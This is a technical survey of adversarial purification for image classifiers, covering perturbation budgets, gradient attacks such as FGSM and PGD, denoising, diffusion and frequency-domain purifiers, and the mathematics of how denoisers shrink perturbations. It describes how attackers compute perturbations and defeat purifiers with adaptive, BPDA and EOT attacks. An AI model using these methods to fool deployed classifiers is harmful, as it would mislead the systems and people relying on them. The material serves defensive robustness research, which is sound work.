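# How learned denoising and reconstruction networks change adversarial perturbations

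## Adversarial perturbations, learned denoisers and how their effect is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research on such perturbations concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes, because a change to an image can be too faint for a person to notice and still alter the predicted class. One proposed defence, called adversarial purification, passes every input through a second network, the purifier, before it reaches the classifier. The purifier has learned to remove noise from images or to rebuild them. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the classifier needs no retraining, which is part of the approach's appeal.

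### Perturbations, norms and budgets

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers shifted the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person because 0.007 on GoogLeNet's numerical scale corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file.

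Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the input has n values, the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker shifts each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then moves by εmn. Each value changes by only ε, but the total effect grows with n, which is about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of the same size moves the sum far less, because it raises the sum through some values and lowers it through others, so its expected effect is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

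Papers on this subject often use two measures of a perturbation's size. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An attack's budget, ε, caps one of these norms. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. That is the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 values, and a perturbation that changed all of them by the full 8/255 would have an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

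Perturbation budgets have to be small for a robustness test to make sense. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may change every value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier could recover from that. But small budgets are artificial, since a real attacker need not respect them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that resisting a norm-bounded attack does not imply resisting more realistic ones, but they defend bounded tests because a defence that fails them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

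### How an attacker computes the perturbation

An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can calculate a gradient: for each pixel value, how fast the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) rises when that value increases. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the classifier's parameters and y is the correct class. Each input value changes by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is designed to be fast. The method does not look for the smallest perturbation that works, and the gradient at the starting image may poorly predict how the loss changes over a step of size ε.

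Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and the attack usually begins at a random point inside it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. It correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open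 Foundation Models* (2025). However, the conjecture depends on the gradients being useful for finding adversarial perturbations, which may not hold when a purifier is placed in front of the classifier.

### Families of purifier

The oldest design is the denoising autoencoder. An encoder compresses the image into a bottleneck, a layer with far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, and a decoder rebuilds the image from those numbers. Training minimises the distance between the rebuilt image and the clean original. The bottleneck has little capacity for faint, pixel-level perturbations, but this also limits how much of the image's own fine detail it can carry.

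Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, addressed the loss of detail with a U-Net, whose skip connections carry information at each resolution directly from the encoder to the decoder. Their version estimates the noise and subtracts the estimate from the input instead of rebuilding the image, so an image that needs no correction can pass almost unchanged.

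A different approach uses a generative model, which has learned what clean images look like. The purifier replaces the input with a nearby image that the model can produce or rates as probable. With a generative adversarial network (GAN), it searches for the generator output closest to the input. A variational autoencoder (VAE) maps the input to a probability distribution over short codes and decodes one of them. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from those before it, and a purifier can use these predictions to move improbable values towards probable ones. All three methods depend on how faithfully the model can reproduce an ordinary photograph.

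Learned image codecs compress pictures with neural networks. An encoder turns the picture into numbers, a rounding step lets those numbers be stored in fewer bits, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from them. Training rewards both small files and accurate pictures, so the codec drops detail that takes many bits to store and adds little to the measured quality. Defenders hope the codec will remove the adversarial perturbation along with that detail.

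Diffusion models, which image generators made familiar, now dominate research on purification. Their forward process adds Gaussian noise in small steps:

xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) · gₜ

where gₜ is fresh random noise and αₜ is a number slightly below 1, fixed in advance by a schedule. Writing ᾱₜ for the product of all the α values up to step t, the steps combine into one: xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · g. The reverse process runs the other way. At each step a network estimates the noise in the current image, the process subtracts a scaled part of that estimate, and most versions then add a little new noise before the next step. A generator starts this from pure noise. A purifier starts from the input image, adds noise only up to an intermediate step, and denoises from there. How much noise it adds is its noise level.

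If pixel values are scaled from −1 to 1, a perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. At a noise level where ᾱₜ is 0.9, the forward process multiplies the perturbation by √0.9, which reduces it only to 0.060, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, more than five times as large. The noising step therefore hides the perturbation but hardly reduces it. Any removal happens in the reverse process, which has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean-looking ones and may discard the perturbation along with the noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation recognisable, while too much destroys the content that the classifier needs. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* describes finding the right amount as an unresolved difficulty.

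Variants differ in how they handle that trade-off. *FlowPure* (2025) distinguishes plain denoising purifiers, such as DiffPure, from guided ones, which steer the reverse process to keep the output close to the input. It also mentions a third kind, ADBM, whose diffusion model is trained with adversarial noise.

### Reconstruction error and surviving perturbation

It seems natural to judge a purifier by how close it brings an attacked image to the original. That distance mixes two things. Let D be the purifier, x the clean image and δ the perturbation. Adding and subtracting D(x) gives

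D(x+δ) − x = [D(x) − x] + [D(x+δ) − D(x)]

The first bracket is the reconstruction error, the change the purifier makes to a clean image. The second is the surviving perturbation, the difference the attack still makes after purification. The shrinkage ratio is the size of this surviving perturbation divided by the size of δ.

A purifier can move an attacked image further from the original while shrinking the attacker's contribution. Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 100 and the attacker raises it to 108. The purifier turns 100 into 120 and 108 into 122. The attacked pixel started 8 away from the original and ends 22 away, but the attacker's contribution has fallen from 8 to 2, a shrinkage ratio of 0.25. If the classifier gives the right answer at 120, it only has to tolerate a shift of 2. Neither reconstruction error nor the shrinkage ratio is enough on its own to score a purifier. A purifier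 that returned the same grey square for every input would have a shrinkage ratio of zero but be useless, while one that returned its input unchanged would have no reconstruction error on clean images but no effect on the attack.

Real purifiers behave like the one in the pixel example. Liao and colleagues tested a bottleneck autoencoder on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After purification, clean images were a mean distance of 0.0360 from the originals. For images attacked with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, the mean distance was 0.0177 before purification and 0.0359 after. The output was about equally far from the original with or without an attack, which suggests that reconstruction error accounted for nearly all of the distance.

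Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how far a diffusion purifier leaves CIFAR-10 images from the originals and, separately, how much it shrinks perturbations. PGD moved images an average ℓ2 distance of 1.077 from the originals, and purification left them 3.641 away. But when they perturbed one image in many random ways and purified every copy with the same random draws, the radius of the set of copies shrank from 1.004 to 0.241, roughly a quarter of its original size. They call this ratio the compression rate and the purified original, D(x), the anchor point. With new draws on each run, the radius grew to 3.282, because a diffusion purifier produces a different output each time, even from an unchanged image. For such a purifier, D(x+δ) − D(x) isolates the attacker's contribution only if both terms share the same draws.

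### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies an attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In work on purifiers, the attacker's knowledge causes the most confusion. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguished three attackers: one unaware of the defence, whom they called zero-knowledge, or oblivious; one who knows the defence's type and how it was trained but lacks the trained network; and one who knows everything. Other papers classify attackers differently. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses "gray box" for an attacker with limited knowledge of the classifier itself, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, complain that the lack of formal definitions has made attacks hard to compare.

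In this report, a grey-box attack is one where the attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the purifier and optimises the perturbation against both networks together. Labels in the original papers can be misleading. Liao and colleagues reported results under "white-box" attacks, a term that normally implies full knowledge, but acknowledged in a footnote that these were oblivious attacks in Carlini and Wagner's sense.

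Carlini and Wagner showed how much this can matter when they tested a network trained to flag attacked images of handwritten digits. The network caught 98.5% of perturbations made by an attacker unaware of it. When they aimed the attack at the secured network, the attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger on average. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard resistance to an unaware attacker as a bare minimum that is no evidence of resistance to later attacks. They allow a defender to keep some things secret, including random numbers newly drawn for each input, but not the algorithm. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that a credible threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit queries.

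A purifier can be hard to attack even when the attacker knows how it works. Some purifiers contain steps with no usable gradient, which attackers handle with BPDA, replacing each such step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. Others use randomness, which attackers average over (EOT) or, in fixed-randomness tests, hold constant. An attack that skips these measures may fail even though harmful perturbations exist within the budget.

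### Robust accuracy, clean cost and the evidence behind them

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, since a better attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues' network had the same weights under one-step and twenty-step attacks, so the 10-point gap in its accuracy is due entirely to the attacks. A robust-accuracy figure therefore means little without the attack's name, its budget and what the attacker knows about the purifier.

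The clean accuracy drop is the accuracy a classifier loses on unattacked inputs when a purifier is placed in front of it. Liao and colleagues defended Inception v3, which classifies 76.7% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 58.3% with the bottleneck autoencoder in front and to 75.3% with their U-Net, drops of 18.4 and 1.4 percentage points. The drop also limits robustness, because an attacker can leave an input unchanged, so worst-case robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

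Researchers have studied purifiers using several kinds of evidence. Comparing images before and after purification shows how much of a given perturbation survives, but cannot rule out that a different perturbation would pass through intact. Mathematical analysis is used to study why perturbations shrink and in which directions, usually for very small perturbations or simplified purifiers. Attack experiments test what an informed attacker can achieve, but their results are only as strong as the attack. Controlled comparisons vary the network design while keeping the classifier, data and attack constant, to find which design feature is responsible for a result.

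Proofs give a lower bound on robustness, whereas attacks give an upper bound. A proof shows that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction, but it holds only for the norm and size that the theorem covers. Researchers also test, in settings close to real use, whether these results carry over to web agents, which are programs that act on web pages for a user, and to protected images, to which the owner has added a perturbation to obstruct unwanted use by AI models. With protected images, the roles are reversed because the person running the purifier is trying to defeat the protection.

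## Measurements of the perturbation before and after denoising

The simplest evidence about a purifier comes from comparing images before and after they pass through it. Liao and colleagues made this comparison for their bottleneck autoencoder and their U-Net, each placed in front of the classifier Inception v3. They trained both networks on 210,000 attacked copies of 30,000 ImageNet photographs, minimising the ℓ1 distance (the sum of absolute pixel differences) between the purified image and the clean original. For the test, they attacked 10,000 other photographs at budgets of 4 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. They computed these grey-box attacks on Inception v3, alone or together with other classifiers.

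The table gives the average distance from the clean original, followed by the classifier's accuracy.

| Purifier | Clean images | Attack, budget 4 | Attack, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 76.7% | 0.0177, 14.5% | 0.0437, 14.4% |
| Bottleneck autoencoder | 0.0360, 58.3% | 0.0359, 51.4% | 0.0360, 36.7% |
| U-Net | 0.0150, 75.3% | 0.0140, 20.0% | 0.0164, 13.8% |

At a budget of 4, the autoencoder doubled the distance between the attacked images and their originals, yet it raised the classifier's accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%. The U-Net reduced the distance by about a fifth, but accuracy reached only 20.0%. At a budget of 16, the U-Net removed more than 60% of the distance, yet the classifier was slightly less accurate than with no purifier.

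Reconstruction error accounts for the autoencoder's large distances but does not explain the U-Net's low accuracy. After denoising with the U-Net, clean images were 0.0150 from the originals and images attacked at budget 4 were 0.0140 away, yet Inception v3 correctly classified 75.3% of the clean images and only 20.0% of the attacked ones. The displacements differed in direction. The attacker chose a direction to which the classifier is very sensitive, and enough of the perturbation remained after denoising to change its prediction.

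Liao and colleagues also tested attacks computed on a different classifier, Inception v4. Against these attacks the U-Net did better than the autoencoder on both measures, so a larger distance is not in itself a good sign. The U-Net's accuracy was 67.5% at a perturbation budget of 4 and 55.7% at a budget of 16, compared with 55.9% and 48.8% for the autoencoder. This is probably because such attacks are less precisely aimed at Inception v3, so the perturbation left after denoising does less harm and the detail lost in the autoencoder matters more.

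### Error amplification

To find out how such a small remainder could do so much damage, Liao and colleagues followed it through the classifier. An image classifier processes its input in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into a new set called activations. Writing f_l(x) for the activations at layer l, they measured how strongly an altered image x′ disturbs that layer:

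disturbance = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

The perturbation is measured as the change in the layer's activations, as a fraction of their size on the clean image. The reported value is the average over 30 attacked images at a budget of 16, before and after the U-Net. The same measurement on images with Gaussian noise serves as a baseline.

Near the input, the U-Net had considerably reduced the perturbation, but the remainder grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it was much larger than the effect of the Gaussian noise and close to the effect of the attack without a purifier. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. Thirty images and a single type of attack are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the accuracies in the table and with the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many small, aligned changes add up.

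The measure compares the purified attacked image with the clean image, so it mixes reconstruction error with surviving perturbation. Comparing f_l(D(x+δ)) with f_l(D(x)) would separate them. The mixing probably matters little here, because the U-Net's reconstruction error lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 points and can't account for much of the disturbance in the top layer.

If the damage appears in the upper layers, the denoiser can be trained to limit it there. Liao and colleagues kept the U-Net and replaced the pixel distance in its training with

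L = ‖f_l(D(x+δ)) − f_l(x)‖

Training adjusts the denoiser's weights but not the classifier's. In one version, l is the last convolutional layer, and in another it is the layer of logits, the scores for each class before the classifier converts them to probabilities. The logit version raised accuracy from 20.0% to 75.2% at a budget of 4 and from 13.8% to 69.2% at a budget of 16, with 76.2% on clean images. The architecture and the training images were the same, so the gain comes from the change in training objective.

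Images from the logit-trained U-Net are further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were, but they disturb the final layer about as much as random noise does. Liao and colleagues plotted the amount each denoiser subtracted from a pixel against the amount the attacker had added, then fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 with no scatter would mean that the denoiser had reversed the attack exactly. The pixel-trained U-Net's slope was below 1, so on average it removed only part of the perturbation. The logit-trained U-Net's slope was above 1, with wide scatter, so on average it subtracted more than the attacker had added, and it also made many other changes.

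The logit-trained denoiser seems to work in two ways. It removes some of the perturbation, and it adds a pattern that makes the image easier to classify. Two further tests suggest that this pattern is not a code specific to the classifier used in training. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised the accuracy of a different network, a ResNet, from 38.4% to 71.7% at a perturbation budget of 16, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. A denoiser trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes raised accuracy on the other 250 from 15.3% to 65.7% at the same budget.

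All these tests used the same kinds of one-step or few-step attacks that generated the training images, and none of the attacks took the denoiser into account. A solution based on the feature-trained version placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition with similar conditions, but attackers later defeated the method by optimising against the denoiser and classifier together.

### Distance and spread under diffusion purification

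Diffusion purifiers are usually trained without attacked images. One intuitive explanation of why they still help, which Yuezhang and Wei trace to the original work on DiffPure, is that they recover the clean image or something very close to it. Yuezhang and Wei tested this on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using 100 noising steps and 100 denoising steps, and found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals. For PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals was 1.077 before purification, about 9.0 after the purifier added noise, and 3.641 after denoising.

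The largest change to any single value grew about tenfold, from 0.031 to 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pixel distances can be large even when a person would not notice the difference, as when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, so Yuezhang and Wei also computed structural similarity. This measure compares patterns of light and dark within small windows and equals 1 for identical images. It fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

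Two variants of the purifier behaved the same way. The variant that denoises without first adding noise ended at a distance of 3.078, and the one that adds noise at the start but not during denoising ended at 2.810. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and an attack that approximated the purifier's gradients, the average distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7.

Random noise has a similar effect to adversarial perturbations. When Yuezhang and Wei replaced the attack with uniform random noise of similar size, purification increased the distance from the original CIFAR-10 images from 1.004 to 3.598, almost the same final distance as with the attack. With larger random noise, purification reduced the distance from 4.015 to 3.823, from 8.030 to 5.258, and from 16.051 to 9.307. The purifier therefore brings an image closer to the original when the image starts far enough away. Standard attacks start much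 closer, at distances smaller than the purifier's own reconstruction error.

That error also makes the surviving perturbation hard to measure. Suppose the reconstruction error is 3.6 and the surviving perturbation is at right angles to it, with a length of 0.24, the radius that Yuezhang and Wei measured with fixed noise draws. The total distance from the clean image is then √(3.6² + 0.24²), or about 3.608. The perturbation adds less than 0.01 to a distance that varies between images by around 0.6. A study that recorded only this distance could hardly detect the perturbation, let alone determine whether the purifier had reduced it.

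The direction in which the purifier moves an image depends mostly on its random noise draws and very little on which small perturbation the image carries. Yuezhang and Wei recorded this direction for each purified image. When they purified one image repeatedly with new draws, the directions had an average correlation of 0.22. When they held the draws fixed and varied the perturbation, the correlation was 0.93. The draws cause about 170 times as much variance as the perturbations. The radius with free draws is 3.282, about fourteen times the radius with fixed draws.

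Fixing the random draws removes this spread from the measurement. However, a real purifier would draw new numbers each time, so fixing them does not establish which situation is the fair test of the defence.

The classifier is robust to most of this random movement. Its accuracy on the clean images was 94.8% without the purifier and about 86% with it, although purification shifted each image roughly three times as far as the PGD attack had. As with the U-Net, the distance an image moves is a poor predictor of whether the classifier will still recognise it.

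### Similarity to clean images as a group, and in meaning

Purification might still help by turning an attacked image into a plausible natural image, even if not the original one, because a classifier trained on natural images might then do well. Yuezhang and Wei tested this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and spread of the features that a neural network computes for two collections of images. A low value means that the collections are statistically similar. Purification reduced the FID between attacked and clean images, which is consistent with this idea.

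A problem appeared in the comparison between purifiers. The table lists FID after purification and robust accuracy in a fixed-randomness test for both the full purifier and the denoising-only variant.

| Denoising steps | Full purifier: FID | Full purifier: robust accuracy | Denoising only: FID | Denoising only: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.1% | 0.192 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.198 | 1.0% | 0.150 | 3.5% |
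| 50 | 0.154 | 8.6% | 0.161 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.140 | 23.7% | 0.184 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.139 | 35.3% | 0.201 | 43.0% |

FID falls as robust accuracy rises for the full purifier but not for denoising alone, so testing only the full purifier would have appeared to confirm the hypothesis. With denoising alone, FID is best at 20 steps, where robust accuracy is 3.5%, and worst at 150 steps, where robust accuracy is 43.0%. The FID values are rough because Yuezhang and Wei had too few attacked images to use the full set of features, but the disagreement between FID and robust accuracy is too large for that alone to explain.

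Similarity in meaning did not track robust accuracy any better. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gives pictures of similar content similar internal representations. By this measure, the full purifier brought attacked images closer to their originals with 10 steps but moved them further away with 150. Robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.3% over the same range, so the purifiers that best restored the CLIP representation were among the least robust. The shrinkage ratio, by contrast, tracks robust accuracy closely across all three variants.

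Similarity to the clean image may still help to predict how much accuracy the classifier loses on clean images, because a purifier that strays too far from the original will eventually destroy information the classifier needs. But similarity is a poor substitute for measuring what happens to the perturbation.

### Where in the frequency range the damage lies

Norms reduce a perturbation to a single number and discard its structure. The Fourier transform can show some of that structure by writing an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves represent broad areas of light and shade, and high-frequency waves represent edges and fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests).

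In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the amplitude and phase spectra of clean and attacked images for several classifiers, attacks and perturbation budgets. The differences in both spectra grew more or less steadily with frequency. The amplitude barely changed at the lowest frequencies, whereas the phase changed to some degree at every frequency.

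Some of the phase result is due to the images themselves and would appear with almost any small perturbation. Natural images have little energy at high frequencies, and a perturbation of a given size shifts the phase of a weak frequency component more than that of a strong one. Pei and colleagues also measured the attacked images before purification, so their results describe the purifier's input, not what remains after purification.

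They went on to calculate what the noising stage of a diffusion purifier does to the same spectra. With ᾱₜ as before, the variance of the change in amplitude at any frequency is approximately

(1 − ᾱₜ)/2 − (1 − ᾱₜ)² / (16 ᾱₜ |x₀(u,v)|)

where |x₀(u,v)| is the amplitude of the original image at that frequency. The first term is the same for every wave and grows with the number of noising steps. The second is a correction that becomes small where the image is strong. The disturbance of the phase depends on the strength of the wave relative to the noise, and it too increases with every step. Noise therefore reaches all frequencies, including the low ones that the attack had left nearly intact. Pei and colleagues conclude that existing diffusion purifiers damage images more than they need to. Their formula for phase does imply that strong waves suffer less than weak ones, so the low frequencies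 of an ordinary photograph have some natural protection.

Their own purifier, FreqPure, is designed to keep the undamaged part. At every denoising step, the diffusion model estimates the final clean image from the current noisy one. FreqPure splits this estimate into amplitude and phase and changes both before denoising continues. It replaces the low-frequency amplitudes with those of the input image, whether or not that image was attacked. The input's low-frequency phases carry some of the perturbation, so FreqPure does not copy them. It lets the estimate's low-frequency phases vary within a set distance of the input's and moves back any that go further. The high frequencies come entirely from the diffusion model.

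FreqPure's output is closer to the original image than DiffPure's. Measured with DINO, a network that learned to represent images without labels, the average similarity between the originals and the images that were attacked and then purified was 0.877 for FreqPure and 0.820 for DiffPure, where 1 is the maximum. The gap was small when measured with CLIP, at 0.956 and 0.949. Given what Yuezhang and Wei found about CLIP, these figures are stronger evidence of better content preservation than of greater robustness.

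Pei and colleagues report robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of 8/255. Under PGD with averaged gradients, FreqPure kept 59.4% of the images correctly classified and DiffPure kept 56.8%. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, they kept 77.4% and 63.6%. Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, so the lower figure for each purifier is the better estimate. Comparing those lower figures reduces FreqPure's advantage from about 14 points to fewer than three. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that accurate gradients for purifiers like theirs are hard to compute quickly, which makes the defences difficult to evaluate.

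The reasoning behind the design is also difficult to defend because attackers don't have to use high frequencies, even though attacks computed in the usual way do their damage mainly there. An attacker who knows that a purifier copies the low-frequency amplitudes from its input has a reason to put the perturbation into them. Whether enough harmful low-frequency perturbations exist within the budget has to be tested, since it can't be determined from the spectra of ordinary attacks. In tests on web pages, some low-frequency perturbations did survive purification.

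### Maps of what survives

A more direct approach is to view the surviving perturbation as an image. Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, using an autoencoder trained in two stages. They first trained it to reproduce about 100 million photographs. They then kept the encoder fixed and adjusted the decoder with gradients from the classifier it was to protect. This second stage trained the decoder to reproduce the parts of an image that the classifier uses and allowed it to drop the rest. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, had 76.0% accuracy alone and 75.0% behind this autoencoder, compared with 72.1% behind one trained only in the first stage.

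For seven photographs, Folz and colleagues ran the clean version and several attacked versions through the autoencoder, then subtracted the clean output from each attacked output. The resulting maps show D(x+δ) − D(x), and because the autoencoder is deterministic, none of the difference comes from random sampling. Folz and colleagues describe the maps as illustrating the structural character of attacks computed through the autoencoder. They adjusted the contrast of each map separately to make it visible, so the maps can show where a residue survived but not how strong it was.

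Their comparison of gradients is easier to evaluate because it covers all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they computed how strongly the classifier's loss responds to each pixel, first for ResNet-50 alone and then for ResNet-50 behind the autoencoder. The structural similarity between the two maps averaged only 0.17. They also mapped the gradient of the autoencoder's reconstruction error with no classifier attached, which had a similarity of 0.46 to the map for the combined system. When an attacker computes gradients through the autoencoder, the pixels that seem most worth changing are largely those the autoencoder reproduces poorly, which lie mostly along edges.

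Folz and colleagues hoped that this shift would protect the classifier, since an attacker who follows the gradients would alter edges rather than the features that determine the class. They computed perturbations through the autoencoder with the basic iterative method, which works like PGD but starts from the clean image, and set the perturbation's ℓ2 norm at about 5% of the image's. These perturbations were weak, and ResNet-50 behind the autoencoder still classified about half of all images correctly.

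Folz and colleagues then computed the perturbations on ResNet-50 alone and passed the attacked images through the autoencoder, which is a grey-box attack in the sense used here. Accuracy at the same perturbation size was zero, as it was without a defence. The one-step attack also worked about as well as on the undefended classifier. A third method, the Carlini and Wagner attack, was less effective after the images passed through the autoencoder. They suspect that its perturbations were fitted too closely to details that the autoencoder discards.

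The attacker with more knowledge therefore did worse than the attacker with less. This cannot be a real property of the defence, because an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can ignore it and submit the second perturbation. The gradients through the autoencoder were leading the attack away from effective perturbations. Folz and colleagues accept the grey-box result and explain it well. They had trained the autoencoder to preserve whatever the classifier uses, and perturbations computed on the classifier consist of exactly that. Adding random noise before the autoencoder restored some resistance but lowered clean accuracy, more so as the noise increased.

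### Denoising the perturbation by itself

All these comparisons involve purifying whole images. Passing only the perturbation δ through the denoiser D would give D(δ), whereas adding δ to an image x changes the output by D(x+δ) − D(x). These quantities are equal for a linear denoiser, but neural networks are not linear, so the two can differ completely.

How much of a perturbation remains after denoising depends on the input it was added to. Suppose a denoiser sets every value smaller than 10 in magnitude to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Denoising a perturbation of 8 by itself gives 0, which suggests that the denoiser removes it completely. But if the same perturbation is added to a value of 100, the denoiser returns 100 for the clean input and 108 for the attacked one, so the full perturbation remains. If the clean value is 5, the denoiser turns it into 0 but leaves the attacked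 value of 13 unchanged, so the perturbation grows from 8 to 13.

Another problem is that trained denoisers learned from photographs, and a perturbation without a photograph beneath it is a faint pattern on a flat background, unlike anything in the training data. The denoiser's output may reflect how it handles unfamiliar input more than how it handles attacks.

A linear description can still be reasonable for small changes around one image. Yuezhang and Wei measured how much random perturbations shrank at sizes from one quarter to four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The shrinkage ratio stayed steady up to 16/255, twice the budget, and began to drift at 32/255, as expected if the purifier acts on small perturbations almost like a fixed linear map. But that map depends on the image and the noise draws, so a perturbation on a blank background passes through a different one.

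### Random perturbations and chosen ones

The shrinkage ratio is attractive as a summary because it is steady and needs no gradients. However, Yuezhang and Wei average it over random perturbations, and an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. They also note that a purifier does not shrink all perturbations equally.

The gap between the average and the worst case can be very large in an image with thousands of values. For example, a purifier for CIFAR-10 might erase every change to the 3,072 values except along 30 directions, which it leaves untouched. A random perturbation has only a small part of its length in those directions, so on average it would shrink to about √(30/3072), or a tenth, of its original size. The purifier would look excellent by this average, which is the usual summary. But an attacker who knew the 30 directions could place the whole perturbation in them, and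 the purifier would not shrink it at all.

Measuring how much a purifier shrinks actual attacks is better than measuring how much it shrinks random noise, but it has a similar limit. A grey-box attack is optimised against the classifier alone, so its perturbation may or may not lie in directions that the purifier preserves. If the purifier removes most of it, an attacker who includes the purifier in the optimisation will look for another perturbation, which will tend to lie where the purifier shrinks least and the classifier reacts most. Measuring the first perturbation is not enough to predict how effective the second will be.

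## Mathematical analysis of what a denoiser does to a small perturbation

Yuezhang and Wei found that a diffusion purifier shrinks small random perturbations to roughly a quarter of their size when its noise draws are held fixed. Statistical theory explains why a denoiser should shrink perturbations and which ones it will leave unchanged. The theory is exact for an ideal denoiser, meaning one with the smallest possible average squared error. Trained networks only come close to that ideal, and applying the theory to a purifier that runs its network a hundred times requires further approximations.

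### Tweedie's formula

Suppose a clean image x reaches the denoiser as y = x + σz, where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every value. Many clean images could have produced the same y. Bayes' rule gives each candidate a weight, its posterior probability, which depends on how common such an image is and how much noise it would take to turn it into y:

p(x|y) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖y − x‖² / 2σ²)

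The average of the candidates under these weights has the smallest expected squared error of any guess, so the ideal denoiser is D(y) = E[x|y]. When the candidates differ a lot, this average can be a blur that resembles none of them.

Tweedie's formula rewrites the average in terms of p(y), the probability density of noisy images. Differentiating p(y) brings down a factor of (x − y)/σ² from each exponential, so

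∇p(y) = p(y) · (E[x|y] − y) / σ²

Dividing by p(y) and rearranging gives

D(y) = y + σ² ∇log p(y)

The gradient of log p(y), called the score, points towards more probable noisy images, and the ideal denoiser moves its input in that direction. Diffusion models depend on this result, because a network that has learned to estimate the noise has also learned the score. According to *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026), the formula is named after Tweedie because Robbins, who published a more general version, credited him with deriving it first.

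### The effect of a small change to the input

Adding a perturbation δ to y leaves the candidates as they were but changes their weights. The derivative of log p(x|y) with respect to y is (x − D(y))/σ², so candidates that lie further along δ than the average gain weight and the others lose it. Averaging the candidates with the new weights gives the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every input value:

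J(y) = Cov(x|y) / σ²

Here Cov(x|y) is the covariance of the candidates, which records how much they vary in each direction. A small perturbation therefore leaves the denoiser as

D(y+δ) − D(y) ≈ Cov(x|y) δ / σ²

*On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (Manor and Michaeli, 2023) proves the identity for J as the first in a series linking higher derivatives of the denoiser to finer details of the posterior. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) traces an equivalent identity for the second derivatives of log p(y) to Hatsell and Nolte (1971). The expression for J is exact for the ideal denoiser, but the last line uses "≈" because δ is finite and J varies with the input.

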